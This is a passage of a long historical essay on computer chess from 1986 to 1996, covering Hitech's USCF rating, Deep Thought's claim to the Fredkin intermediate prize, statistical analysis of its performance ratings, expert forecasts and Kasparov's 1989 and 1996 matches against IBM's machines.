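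Hitech could not have won the intermediate prize through this match, because the rule that Hsu described in the AIList Digest required 25 consecutive games. According to Hyatt, the USCF did not count matches toward computers' ratings. If it had counted this one, with K at 16, the surplus of 1.5 points would have added only 24 points to Hitech's published rating, bringing it to 2431.

### Refusals and preparation

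Lyman arranged the Denker match because the best programs rarely had a chance to play titled players of similar strength. Berliner reported that even in open tournaments, about a third of players used their right not to face a computer, and about 80% of the rest seemed well prepared for Hitech. Some told Berliner's team that they had collected every Hitech game they could find in case they had to play it.

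In Jones's online discussion *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, a tournament director who had once beaten Hitech at the World Open recalled that most players there had signed a sheet to avoid playing it, but he had missed the sheet. That share is much higher than Berliner's third, but the director was writing decades later about a single event. He also recalled that refusals became more common as the programs improved, until organisers could ban computers altogether. Berliner wrote that by May 1990 only three or four important American tournaments were still open to computers.

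Because some players refused to play Hitech, it played fewer games, and its opponents were no longer a fair sample of the players at each rating. This could have made its rating too low or too high. If the players who refused were those who did badly against computers, the rating was too low. If they were strong players who saw no reason to risk a loss, Hitech met fewer of the opponents it found hardest, and the rating was too high.

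The effect of preparation is easier to see. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes the computer scientist Donald Michie on a style that David Levy had developed for playing machines. Levy kept the position blocked, avoided tactics and waited for the program to drift into trouble. According to Michie, this did not work against human masters but scored heavily against computers. Opponents who learned such methods played better against Hitech than their ratings indicated, which held down Hitech's rating. Since its earliest opponents had been careless, the machine probably improved by more than 46 points between July 1986 and July 1988.

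Hitech's 1988 rating was more useful than its 1986 rating for predicting a match against the world champion, even though it made progress look slower. By 1988 opponents were preparing for the program, as a champion with $100,000 at stake certainly would.

FIDE's refusal to rate machines was another obstacle. In a 1981 agreement, reproduced in BB+'s *FIDE/ICCA agreement (1981/2)*, FIDE recognised the International Computer Chess Association as the official body for computer tournaments and agreed to ratify the titles it awarded. Computers were to have separate titles and championships from people. In the same discussion, Hyatt recalled that FIDE later offered to register computers for $10,000, the same amount as the intermediate prize, and that nobody paid the fee.

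Hitech had only an American rating. Its 2405 was equivalent to about 2305 to 2335 internationally, by Hsu's conversion. It also played four games against foreign players in 1988 and scored 2.5 points, but those games couldn't give it a FIDE rating.

### Berliner's projection

Berliner's article on the Pennsylvania championship came out on 15 September 1988, a week before the Denker match. It included a forecast and, unlike any of those Kristof collected in 1982, an explicit calculation to support it. Berliner started from MacHack VI, an MIT program that was the first to play well enough for a national rating and reached about 1440 in 1966 or 1967. Hitech's 2405 was 965 points higher, a gain of 43.9 points a year over 22 years, which Berliner rounded to 45. He wrote that if progress continued at that rate, a computer could be expected to be world champion by 1998.

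He didn't say what rating the champion would have. But ten years at 45 points a year would add 450 points and bring the best computer to 2855, which is about Kasparov's 1988 level on the USCF scale. The forecast was in effect that a computer would match Kasparov, assuming Kasparov did not improve. If the champion's rating rose by 5 points a year, the gap would close at only 40 points a year, and the computer would not catch up until late 1999.

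The date depends even more on the period used to measure the rate. Hitech's rating had risen by 172 points since October 1985, or about 63 a year, a rate that would have closed the 450-point gap by late 1995. In the last two years, however, it had gained only 23 points a year, and at that pace a computer would not have caught up until about 2008. Berliner sensibly used the whole 22 years, which averaged out the effects of individual machines and of careless or well-prepared opponents. But he had to treat several different programs as points on one line, although their ratings had risen in jumps. The CHESS programs, for instance, rose from about 1600 to about 1900 when they were run on a faster computer.

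Berliner qualified the forecast by noting that progress had not always been continuous and that it was very hard to predict exactly what a program would need to become champion. He also expected the very best players to keep finding weaknesses in computer play until programmers had filled most of the gaps in their machines' knowledge. That would delay the date, since a champion could exploit a gap that masters had missed.

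He also mentioned developments that could bring the date forward. New search methods looked promising, and a single chip could now search six times as fast as Hitech. The extra speed would add about one ply, or 200 rating points. Hsu later wrote that the diminishing returns Thompson had measured did not appear when faster machines were built. If every sixfold increase in speed added 200 points, the new chip alone would provide more than four years of progress at Berliner's rate. Closing the whole gap of 450 points would take a machine about 56 times as fast as Hitech, examining some 10 million positions a second.

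Experts still disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the world champion. At the National Open that spring, the former world champion Mikhail Tal told Time that no computer would ever threaten Kasparov, because chess takes imagination and computers have none. Berliner replied that "Ever is far too long a time." After the Denker match, he told the Standard-Examiner that he expected a computer champion within ten years, possibly sooner. By March 1989, according to Keene, he was predicting that computers could outplay the champion within four years. If so, he had brought his forecast forward by about five years in six months.

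The change in those months came from Deep Thought, the faster machine that Hsu and other Carnegie Mellon students had built. It had already finished ahead of Hitech at the Fredkin Masters Open in May 1988, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*. At a gain of 45 points a year, the best computer would have reached 2500 in about September 1990, but Deep Thought met the condition for the intermediate prize before the end of 1988.

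## The intermediate prize, 1988: Deep Thought's 25 games

On 17 December 1988, Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, announced in the AIList Digest that Deep Thought had met the requirements for the $10,000 intermediate prize. He said the prize required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, and that Deep Thought had achieved about 2660 on the USCF scale. He added that the claim would not be official until the USCF had certified the results.

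According to the Chessprogramming wiki's article *Deep Thought*, which cites Berliner's report on the award, the 25 games had to come from tournaments against people. Deep Thought beat Hitech and won a computer championship in Orlando that November, but those games did not count.

The 25 games had to be consecutive only in the sense that the team could not leave out bad results in the middle of a run. The rule did not require 25 straight wins, which a machine that wins 70% of its games would achieve about once in 7,500 attempts. Deep Thought lost one game and drew another in the tournament that preceded its claim. *DeepThought*, an essay by Anonymous Rebel that circulated on computer bulletin boards, wrongly says that the team won the money "for winning 25 straight games in world competition". The essay lists a May 1989 Discover magazine article as its source, so the mistake may have begun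 there or in the retelling.

Robert Hyatt's recollection is much closer. Hyatt (2001), in *Re: Computer Chess History*, remembered a rating above 2650 over 24 consecutive games.

### The students and their machine

Deep Thought grew out of a disagreement about Hitech. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled that in 1985 Berliner's team asked him to help design hardware for evaluating positions. He produced a design on paper that neither side liked. Then he reread the papers on Belle and concluded that Hitech's 64 chips were unnecessary, because one chip could generate all the moves. He wrote to tell Berliner, who by Hsu's account "blew up" and accused him of wasting his time. Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung, told him that he had annoyed someone in the department and had better write his ideas down properly. While writing them, Hsu realised he could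 build the chip himself.

Hsu estimated that Belle was about 800 points below the world champion. By Thompson's figure of 200 points per ply, closing that gap would take four more plies, and so a machine about 1,000 times as fast. Hsu and his office mate had discussed this as new students. They thought such a machine would be a fine piece of engineering, but neither believed it would beat the champion.

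The chip took six months to design and four more to arrive from the factory. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that it held 35,925 transistors and could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips. Thomas Anantharaman, another graduate student, adapted a chess program he had written for fun. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Hitech, and Andreas Nowatzyk joined them, and in seven weeks they built a machine called ChipTest for the 1986 North American computer championship. Its parts were worth at most $1,000. ChipTest finished with an even score in 1986 and won every game in 1987.

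Kung then provided about $5,000 for a successor, which Hsu named Deep Thought after the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A workstation controlled its chess hardware, which fitted on one circuit board with 250 chips, including two of Hsu's move generators. By August 1988 Deep Thought searched about 750,000 positions a second, more than four times as many as Hitech. Mike Browne completed the five-man team.

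The students worked without official sponsorship or direct faculty supervision. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid to manufacture Hsu's chips, but the students scrounged many of ChipTest's parts from other projects. *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson, 1989) reported instead that DARPA had paid for the whole project.

Deep Thought was faster than earlier machines, and it also searched differently. At the 1986 championship Hsu noticed that programs sometimes entered a line of forced moves without calculating how it would end, and that the winner had simply been lucky. His remedy, the singular extension, searches further along a line when a side has only one good reply. A player about to lose a trapped bishop, for example, usually has fewer and fewer adequate replies, so the extra search tends to find the loss sooner than an ordinary search would. In one game, the method let the machine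 announce a checkmate 19 moves ahead.

The team also found a way to tune the evaluation function without relying on a strong player's judgement. The function had about 120 adjustable weights for features such as piece placement and pawn structure. Nowatzyk took 900 master games and assumed that the position after the master's move was usually better than the positions after the moves the master had rejected. His program then adjusted all the weights together to best fit those preferences. This took a few days, whereas testing one weight at a time would have taken years. The builders judged the result no worse than the hand-tuned evaluations of Hitech and Cray Blitz, though perhaps no better.

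### Pittsburgh, the U.S. Open and Long Beach

Deep Thought first played people in a tournament at the Fredkin Masters Open in Pittsburgh, from 28 to 30 May 1988. It tied for second among more than 20 masters, according to *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*. Hitech scored 3.5 points from six games. The database page *Deep Thought (Computer)* contains six of Deep Thought's games from Pittsburgh that year, with four wins, a draw and a loss. If these are the Masters Open games, Deep Thought finished a point ahead of Hitech.

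Hsu recalled a performance rating of 2551 for the event. A score of 4.5 out of 6 would produce that figure against opponents averaging about 2350 or 2360, which is plausible for a masters' tournament. But the Chessprogramming wiki also gives 2551 as Deep Thought's overall rating that November, so Hsu may have confused the two ratings when he was interviewed 17 years later.

Deep Thought did less well at the U.S. Open in August. It scored 8.5 points from 12 games and tied for eighteenth place with several players, including Arnold Denker, who lost his match to Hitech the following month. It lost points because of faults in both its hardware and its software. It could have drawn against the grandmaster Lev Alburt by repeating the position, but a bug made it give up the draw, and it lost.

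It also beat Igor Ivanov, an international master whom Berliner considered as strong as an average grandmaster. Hsu was worried because he had watched a recording of Ivanov easily beating Hitech. Ivanov read a magazine early in the game, but he put it down by move 19 and resigned on move 29.

The decisive tournament was the Software Toolworks Championship, held in Long Beach, California, over Thanksgiving weekend. The prize fund was $130,000, and the entrants included the former world champion Mikhail Tal. Deep Thought won six games, drew one and lost one, and its 6.5 points tied it for first place with the British grandmaster Tony Miles. Machines were not eligible for prize money, so Miles kept the $10,000 first prize. Deep Thought's builders were about to claim the same amount from the Fredkin fund.

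In the third round Deep Thought, playing Black, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in 43 moves. Larsen still had a FIDE rating of 2560 and ranked 96th in the world, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). Hsu called him the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Grandmasters had already lost to computers under other conditions, Denker to Hitech in a match and Michael Stean to a program in a game of very fast chess in 1977.

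Deep Thought's only loss was to Walter Browne, who had needed two attempts to beat Belle's king and rook ten years earlier.

Some chronologies list a separate result for Deep Thought at the American Open. The chronology Hyatt was answering in 2001 lists Larsen's defeat at the American Open and the tie with Miles at the U.S. Open. Both happened at Long Beach, so neither is an additional result.

Deep Thought's performance rating at Long Beach was 2745. A score of 6.5 out of 8 puts a performance rating about 250 points above the opponents' average, so its opponents must have averaged about 2495 on the USCF scale. The result was much better evidence than Hitech's 2507 in Pennsylvania, which came against far weaker opponents.

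### Which games counted

Deep Thought had played 42 rated games when Hsu announced the claim, and he did not list the 25 he was using. His statement that the machine had "now" met the requirements suggests that the run ended at Long Beach or soon after.

Deep Thought's performance rating was 2660 over the whole run and 2745 over the eight games at Long Beach. If those eight were the last games of the run, its performance rating over the other 17 was about 2620, so the overall result did not depend on one exceptional weekend.

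The 25-game run also can't have included much of the U.S. Open. Belle's opponents at the same event in 1983 averaged about 2210, by the usual account. If Deep Thought's were similar, its score of 8.5 out of 12 gave it a performance rating below 2400. If the run included all 12 of those games and the eight from Long Beach, Deep Thought would have needed a performance rating of about 3200 in the other five to reach 2660, which is higher than any human player has achieved.

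The run most likely began at the very end of the U.S. Open or just after it. Subtracting the six Pittsburgh games and the 12 at the U.S. Open from the 42 leaves 24, one fewer than the 25 the rule required. That timing would also fit the statement by Hsu and colleagues that the machine's performance rating exceeded 2600 in games played after August 1988, when it reached full speed.

Deep Thought also met Marsland's version of the rule, a published USCF rating of 2500, so the exact wording matters less. On 10 November 1988, two weeks before Long Beach, John Nagle wrote in the AIList Digest that Deep Thought had just passed 2500. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Long Beach raised its rating to 2551. The two reports agree well, since with a K-factor of 16, a player rated about 2515 who scored 6.5 points from eight games against that field would have gained about 36 points.

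### The margin of error

The standard error of a performance rating depends on the player's score and on how many games end in draws. If a player scores a fraction p of the points, and the result of a single game has standard deviation s, then the standard error in rating points is approximately

SE = 400 / (ln 10 × p(1 − p)) × s / √25

If Deep Thought scored 70% in its run, each percentage point of the score corresponded to about 8.3 rating points. At that score, the standard error would be about 55 points if 40% of its games were draws (s ≈ 0.33), and about 70 points if only 13% were (s ≈ 0.42). The lower draw rate is probably more accurate, since Deep Thought drew 15 of the 116 games in the database.

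A rating of 2660 is 160 points above the threshold, or between 2.3 and 2.9 standard errors. If the 25 games had been chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence that the machine's true strength exceeded 2500 on the USCF scale.

But the rule accepted any 25 consecutive games, and a record of 42 games contains 18 such runs, starting with games 1 through 18. Because these runs overlap heavily, the best of them overstates the machine's strength less than the best of 18 separate series would. Even so, if the machine's strength never changed, the best run would overstate it by about 0.8 standard errors on average, or roughly 50 points.

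The effect is largest for a machine just below the threshold. With a standard error of 65 points, a machine whose true strength was 2450 would have about a 22% chance of reaching 2500 in a single 25-game run chosen beforehand. Over 42 games, which contain 18 such runs, it would have about an even chance of reaching 2500 in at least one. A team that kept entering tournaments would eventually win the prize with a machine somewhat weaker than the rule intended.

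Deep Thought cleared the threshold by too much for this to be a likely explanation. A machine of exactly 2500 strength would produce a run of 2660 or better about 3% of the time in 42 games. Deducting 50 points from 2660 still leaves 2610, and that deduction is probably too large, because part of the difference between Deep Thought's best run and its earlier results was real improvement. It became faster during the summer, and its builders repaired some of the faults that had hurt it at the U.S. Open.

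### Grandmaster or international master?

The caption to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Thought team with Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1988) refers to grandmaster-level performance, while other accounts refer to international master status. The disagreement is largely about which federation's rating scale to use. Hsu put American ratings 70 to 100 points above international ones. Berliner, who disagreed with him on much else, made a similar conversion in 1990, from a FIDE performance of 2592 to about 2690.

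| Measure | USCF scale | Approximate FIDE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the prize | 2500 | 2400–2430 |
| Deep Thought's rating after Long Beach | 2551 | 2451–2481 |
| Its performance over the 25 games | 2660 | 2560–2590 |
| Its performance at Long Beach | 2745 | 2645–2675 |

The threshold was therefore close to 2400 on the international scale, the rating FIDE required for its international master title. A machine could have won the intermediate prize without being as strong as a typical grandmaster. Deep Thought did better than the rule required. Its performance over the 25 games would have exceeded 2500 even on FIDE's scale, though its overall rating would not have.

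The overall rating probably understated the machine's strength that November because it included the U.S. Open, while the 25-game figure probably overstated it. Deducting 50 points for the choice of run and converting to FIDE terms reduces 2660 to between 2510 and 2540, which is too close to 2500 for a sample of 25 games to show whether the machine's strength was above that level.

Deep Thought's results against titled players were also mixed. By the time of the claim, it had won five and drawn two of its seven games against international masters, an impressive record. It had played only three games against grandmasters, beating Larsen and losing to Alburt and Browne, which was hardly enough to show that it was their equal.

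By the summer of 1990, according to its builders, Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament-speed games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 against international masters. If the first figure includes the three games from 1988, it had scored four points from seven against grandmasters since then. An even score suggests that it was about as strong as the grandmasters it met, though with so few games the margin of error is around 100 rating points. Its USCF rating was then 2552, only one point higher than after Long Beach. Hsu and colleagues placed that rating in the bottom half of the grandmaster range.

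That assessment seems fair. Many grandmasters had FIDE ratings below 2500, and some of them would have had trouble scoring 6.5 points at Long Beach. "Weak grandmaster" and "strong international master" describe nearly the same strength, and Deep Thought played at about that level. It could not hold either title. According to Anonymous Rebel, Anantharaman said, "You can't claim to be a grandmaster unless you are a human being."

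Another reason to treat the 1988 results with caution is that few opponents knew what they were facing. Hsu later described Deep Thought as "a sneak attack on the chess world" because the only well-known machine before it was Hitech. Hitech's own early results had benefited from careless opponents.

Lawson argued that the masters who lost to Deep Thought had arrogantly played their usual sharp chess. To test this, he played the machine himself over the telephone, with half an hour for each side. David Levy advised him to "do nothing, but do it very well". Lawson chose an unusual third move to take the machine out of its library of prepared openings, and it replied with two positional mistakes. By move 32 he had a winning position. He then made several errors in a hurry and ran out of time on move 44, when he was probably losing. One fast game, which Lawson lost, is weak evidence, but he outplayed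 the machine for a while by avoiding tactics, even though he had not played a tournament game for ten years.

### Forecasts of the milestone

In January 1988 a reporter in Paris asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Hitech beat Denker eight months later, and Deep Thought beat Larsen two months after that.

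The result surprised other experts besides Kasparov. In *Henceforward*, a column published on the day of Hsu's announcement, Keene (1988) admitted that he had never truly believed computers would defeat grandmasters. Nigel Short, whom Lawson described as the world's third strongest player, wondered whether he should look for a second career.

A forecast based on speed alone, rather than chess intuition, would have been more accurate. Deep Thought searched about 4.3 times as many positions a second as Hitech. If a sixfold increase in speed was worth 200 points, that should have added about 160 points to Hitech's 2405, for a rating near 2565. Deep Thought's actual rating after Long Beach was 2551.

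The close agreement between the calculated and actual ratings is partly luck. The same calculation starting from Belle's speed and its rating of 2208 to 2250 gives only 2380 to 2420, about 130 to 170 points below Deep Thought's rating. Much of the difference presumably came from improvements in the search, such as singular extensions, and perhaps from better evaluation. A forecaster working in 1983 from Belle's speed alone would therefore have expected the intermediate prize to need a faster machine than it did. By the summer of 1988, Hitech's results reflected several years of better programming, which made Hitech a more useful starting point.

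### Berliner's double role

Berliner, who ran both the Fredkin fund and the Hitech team, published the report on the award in AI Magazine in 1989. If Deep Thought's claim had failed, Hitech would have had more time to qualify.

Lawson called Berliner the head of the Deep Thought project, but the builders said explicitly that the faculty members who worked on computer chess had no connection with their team. Campbell, however, had moved to the team from the Hitech project, and ChipTest contained some code that he took from Hitech, which Hsu said the team had publicly acknowledged. According to Hsu, the team avoided looking at either program's code when it built Deep Thought.

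Relations between the two groups were good for a time despite the quarrel of 1985. Berliner invited the students to a party at his home, and the groups played many test games between their machines. Hsu still would not disclose the results in 2005, because Berliner had asked the students to keep them private.

By the spring of 1990 Berliner and Hsu were arguing in public about speed and knowledge, and about who deserved the first-place trophy from the 1989 North American computer championship, where their machines had tied. Berliner also accused Hsu and Anantharaman of going through his computer files without permission. Hsu replied that Berliner had agreed to let Anantharaman copy a table of values, and that he himself had looked in the unprotected directory only before he learned the table was there. Neither man mentioned the intermediate prize in that exchange, although both were raising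 old grievances, and there is no sign that Berliner contested or delayed the award. His report said Deep Thought had "astounded everyone" by beating Ivanov.

The rule also limited what he could have done, because the USCF certified the results and anyone with the opponents' ratings and the scores could check the arithmetic.

The need for certification may explain why sources date the prize differently. The Computer History Museum dates its photograph of the winning team to 1988, while the Chessprogramming wiki dates the payment to 1989. Deep Thought had played the qualifying games by December 1988, so 1988 is the better date for measuring progress.

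By the summer of 1990, Hsu, Anantharaman and Campbell had left Carnegie Mellon, which held the prize money, for IBM. The strongest candidate for the $100,000 prize was no longer a Carnegie Mellon project.

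## Waiting for the champion prize, 1989 to 1996

The Fredkin fund paid the intermediate prize in August 1989, which left only the $100,000 champion prize. In the preface to a book of papers on computer chess, Ken Thompson, who had shared the master prize in 1983, described a program's victory over the world champion as "in sight" (Thompson, 1990). The book's editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, thought it might take a few more years but was inevitable. They pointed to a match in December 1989 in which Deep Thought, playing from Pittsburgh by telephone, beat David Levy in all four games. Levy had beaten Cray Blitz by the same score in 1984.

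Marsland had changed his mind since 1984, when a conference panel discussed when a computer would become the best chess player in the world. Monty Newborn said in five years, Robert Hyatt and Tony Scherzer said around the end of the century, and Thompson said only that it was bound to happen eventually. Marsland said "never", or at least not until someone knew the limits of human skill.

### The Edmonton survey

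The broadest evidence of what experts expected comes from the world computer championship in Edmonton in May 1989, which Deep Thought won. In Levy and Newborn's book *How Computers Play Chess*, 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended estimated the year in which a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Jay Whitley summarized their answers in an online discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993). The average was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Hsu said 1994, Larry Kaufman 1995, Hyatt 2000, Levy 2014 and David Cahlander never.

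The median is a better guide to the group's opinion than the average, because the average leaves out anyone who answered "never" and a few very late dates could have raised it. The question also didn't specify whether the program had to win a match or only a single game. Hyatt, who took part, said he had understood it to mean a match. Anyone who had a single game in mind would presumably have given an earlier date.

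Levy's answer is surprising because it was 20 years later than his own projection. In 1986 he had plotted the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the champion's level in 1994. He evidently did not expect progress to continue at that rate.

In June 1989, John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* that a program could plausibly beat the champion within ten years "under normal match conditions" (McCarthy, 1989). He thought that known techniques and expected advances in hardware would be enough, and that the winning program would probably use special chess hardware.

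### Kasparov's two wins

The survey and McCarthy's forecast both came before Deep Thought had played the champion. It played Garry Kasparov in a two-game exhibition at the New York Academy of Art on 22 October 1989, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Thought 1989*. Kasparov received $10,000 and prepared by studying 50 of the machine's best games. Keene reported in *Deep end* that Kasparov had found that Deep Thought played badly when an opponent gradually restricted its pieces and in openings it seldom used.

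Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) described the games. In the first, Kasparov played the Sicilian Defence but avoided his usual sharp attack and slowly outmanoeuvred the machine. Hsu resigned for Deep Thought after 52 moves and two and a half hours. In the second, Deep Thought gave up its queen early and spent much of the game fending off checkmate. Its operators resigned after move 37. Kasparov called the machine's mind "too straight and too primitive", according to The Harvard Crimson.

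On a single rating scale, Deep Thought was 314 to 344 points below Kasparov. That gave it an expected score of 12% to 14%, or about a quarter of a point over two games, so two losses were the most likely result. Sports Illustrated reported a difference of 244 points, which would imply an expected score of about 20%, but it compared Deep Thought's American rating of 2551 with Kasparov's international rating of 2795.

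The score alone is weak evidence of the size of the gap. If half the games between two players end in draws, a player only 100 rating points weaker will still lose both games of a two-game match about one time in seven. Based on the ratings, which are better evidence, a machine that only just qualified for the intermediate prize could expect to score about one point in ten games against Kasparov.

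The exhibition's conditions also limit what it showed. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, describe it as a fast-play match, so it did not test strength at tournament speed. Deep Thought also ran on experimental hardware, with six processors that together searched more than two million positions a second. Hsu and colleagues were disappointed with its play, and they went back to two processors after finding defects in the software for the larger versions.

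The two-processor Deep Thought played Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion who was about to challenge Kasparov for the title, in February 1990. It played one of its best games for 50 moves and reached a clearly drawn position, but then blundered and lost. Its builders thought a reliable six-processor version would have been fast enough to avoid the mistake. One game can't establish that, but it suggests the machine could play evenly with someone of Karpov's class for much of a game.

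### The forecast from speed

After Kasparov's victory, some people still expected a computer to become world champion soon. In February 1990 the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that ran computer-chess tournaments, expected this within four years, or by early 1994. The magazine did not give his reasons.

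Deep Thought's builders explained their forecast in the October 1990 issue of Scientific American. IBM's planned successor was to search about a billion positions a second. Hsu was working on a chip that would be more than three times as fast as the whole of Deep Thought. The team planned to run 1,000 of these chips in parallel and expected them to be at least 300 times as fast as a single chip. The gain would be less than 1,000-fold because the chips couldn't divide the work perfectly.

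A billion positions a second is about 1,300 times Deep Thought's speed. Each extra ply multiplies the search by six, so the new machine could search four plies deeper (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296). At 200 rating points a ply, it would be 800 points stronger. Deep Thought had been performing at about 2600, so the builders projected a rating of 3400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record. They were evidently using the American scale, on which his record of about 2800 would have been roughly 2900.

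The builders thought that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992".

This forecast depended on finishing an ambitious machine within two years. It also assumed that each ply would continue to add 200 points at depths of 14 or 15 plies, which went well beyond the evidence. Thompson's experiments with Belle had shown diminishing returns after seven plies. Results against people had been more encouraging, but they covered machines only up to Deep Thought's level. But the projected margin of 500 points left a lot of room for error. If each new ply had added only 100 points, the machine would have reached 3000 and still been stronger than Kasparov.

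Kasparov disagreed. He told the builders privately that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "but not Karpov and me!" He thought the very best players could prepare for a computer's particular weaknesses, and that human imagination would win.

The argument from preparation was stronger than the argument from imagination, because Kasparov had just won two games through preparation. Bob Meadley, an Australian correspondent quoted in *Chess and Computers*, questioned the second argument, asking why a program could not succeed with sound technique and strategy but no originality. He added that some human champions had been dull.

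Schaeffer raised a more technical objection on a panel at a 1991 conference on artificial intelligence. In the written version, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he predicted that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up positions that a program did not understand at all, and that making the program 1,000 times faster would not help. Hsu's team was planning almost exactly that increase in speed. But Schaeffer had shown only that such positions existed. To win a match, Kasparov would have to reach them often enough against a program that chose its moves to avoid bad positions.

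Marsland, on the same panel, expected the champion to lose an informal game to a computer within ten years (by 2001) and a 12-game match within 25 (by 2016). His forecast also relied on computers becoming faster and having more memory. He thought the champion's early losses would come from lapses of concentration, which would explain why he allowed 15 more years for the match.

Hyatt became more pessimistic, and by March 1993 he had moved his estimate from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020. He wrote in the discussion with Phelps and Whitley that the reason was a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years. A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing. A passed pawn with no friendly pawns beside it may win the game, or it may tie down the pieces that have to defend it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead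 to find out. In a recent tournament Cray Blitz had created such a pawn from a solid position, rated its prospects highly, and been lucky to draw.

Hyatt accepted that deep search would make computers almost overwhelming in tactics, but he expected Kasparov and Karpov to survive them. His experience was a reason to doubt that progress would continue in a straight line, though it came from Cray Blitz, a slower program than the one IBM was planning. He also doubted that IBM's program would reach 14 plies.

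Another contributor, Paul Rubin, guessed that a computer would beat the champion in a game in 1996 but never in a match. He argued that once a champion had lost a game and the machines were obviously still improving, the champion would have no reason to risk a match.

### Berliner's rules of 1991

The Deep Thought team predicted success by 1992, so the fund needed to define success clearly. Berliner published three pages of rules in mid-1991, which may have been the first to make the match condition explicit. In the book that Thompson introduced, Marsland still described the prize as being for "attaining world-champion status", whereas accounts from 1997 specify a regulation match.

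Those later accounts don't give a minimum number of games or the time limits, and they don't explain how to identify the champion if more than one player claimed the title. They also don't name anyone with the authority to settle a disputed claim. Presumably either Berliner or Carnegie Mellon made the final decision.

A long match would have made the prize much less likely to go to a machine still weaker than the champion, but it would have been harder to arrange. World championship matches at the time could last 24 games, while Marsland's forecast was for a match of 12. If half the games were drawn, a machine rated 100 points below the champion would win about 9% of six-game matches, about 4% of 12-game matches and about 1% of 24-game matches.

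### Two world champions

The world title split in 1993, when Kasparov and his challenger, Nigel Short, rejected FIDE's arrangements for their match and founded the Professional Chess Association (PCA) to run it. Kasparov won. FIDE took away his title and organised its own championship match, in which Karpov beat the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman. That left two world champions and no agreement on how they might play each other. In 1994 a Deseret News chess column, *Fischer made a point with 1975 refusal*, still raised the question of what rules such a match would use.

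Berliner had written his rules two years before the split. If they required a program to beat "the world champion", its makers could have claimed the prize after a win over either Karpov, who held FIDE's official title, or Kasparov, who had won the undivided title in 1985, defended it against Karpov three times, and never lost it in a match. Most of the chess world regarded Kasparov as the stronger player, so a win over Karpov alone would have been a weaker claim to the prize.

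The ambiguity mattered less because IBM wanted to play Kasparov. It had hired Deep Thought's builders for that purpose, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. In January 1996 Kasparov's new organisation, the PCA, announced that it had lost its main sponsor, the chip maker Intel. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1996* attributes the loss partly to Kasparov's decision to play a match against an IBM computer.

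### From Hong Kong to Philadelphia

The builders had hoped to finish the machine in 1992, but it was still incomplete in 1995. That June, Hsu (1995) announced in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* that IBM had accepted an invitation from the ACM to play Kasparov the following February. The new chip existed only as a simulation that searched about one position a second. Hsu expected the real chip to search three to five million positions a second, and planned to use between 128 and 512 of them.

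Hsu was writing just after a disappointing world computer championship in Hong Kong. His team had entered an older machine under the name Deep Blue Prototype, and in the last round it lost to Fritz, a German program running on a personal computer. The prototype had left its library of opening moves too early. It later found a better move, but the telephone connection failed, and after the restart it had too little time to find the move again. Before that round, Hsu had put the prototype's chance of winning the tournament at about 90%, because it had easily beaten Fritz in test games. He resolved to take opening preparation far more seriously.

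Fritz had already beaten Kasparov in a game at a 1994 blitz tournament, with five minutes for each side, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017). Fast chess suits computers because people make more tactical mistakes when they have little time. The win did not count toward the champion prize.

The match in Philadelphia, from 10 to 17 February 1996, was played at tournament speed. IBM's *Rules* (1996), a summary of the contract for spectators, gave each player two hours for the first 40 moves, an hour for the next 20 and 30 minutes for the rest. The player with more points over six games would win the match and 80% of the $500,000 prize fund. If the match was drawn 3–3, the players would share the money equally. The International Computer Chess Association oversaw the match and could replace the arbiter, Mike Valvo, if he was unable to officiate. IBM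 could change the machine's hardware or software during the games, but any work in the playing hall had to be done when it was not Kasparov's move.

Deep Blue could now search about 100 million positions a second, and it won the first game. No reigning world champion had lost to a computer at tournament speed before. Kasparov won the second game, and two draws left the score at 2–2. He said after the fourth game that he was exhausted, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chess Master Beats Computer*. Campbell praised his defence. Levy, who had said in the Edmonton survey that a computer victory was 25 years away, compared Deep Blue's clear and direct moves to those of the former world champion Bobby Fischer. Kasparov then won the last two games and the match, 4–2.

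Deep Blue had beaten the champion in a regulation game, but the prize required winning a regulation match, which is much harder. A score of 2 out of 6 corresponds to playing about 120 rating points below the opponent. If half the games are drawn, a machine that much weaker than the champion will win at least one of six games about 40% of the time, but will win the match only about 5% of the time. If the prize had rewarded a single win, a machine clearly weaker than Kasparov would have had a good chance of collecting it, and that chance would have grown with each new match.

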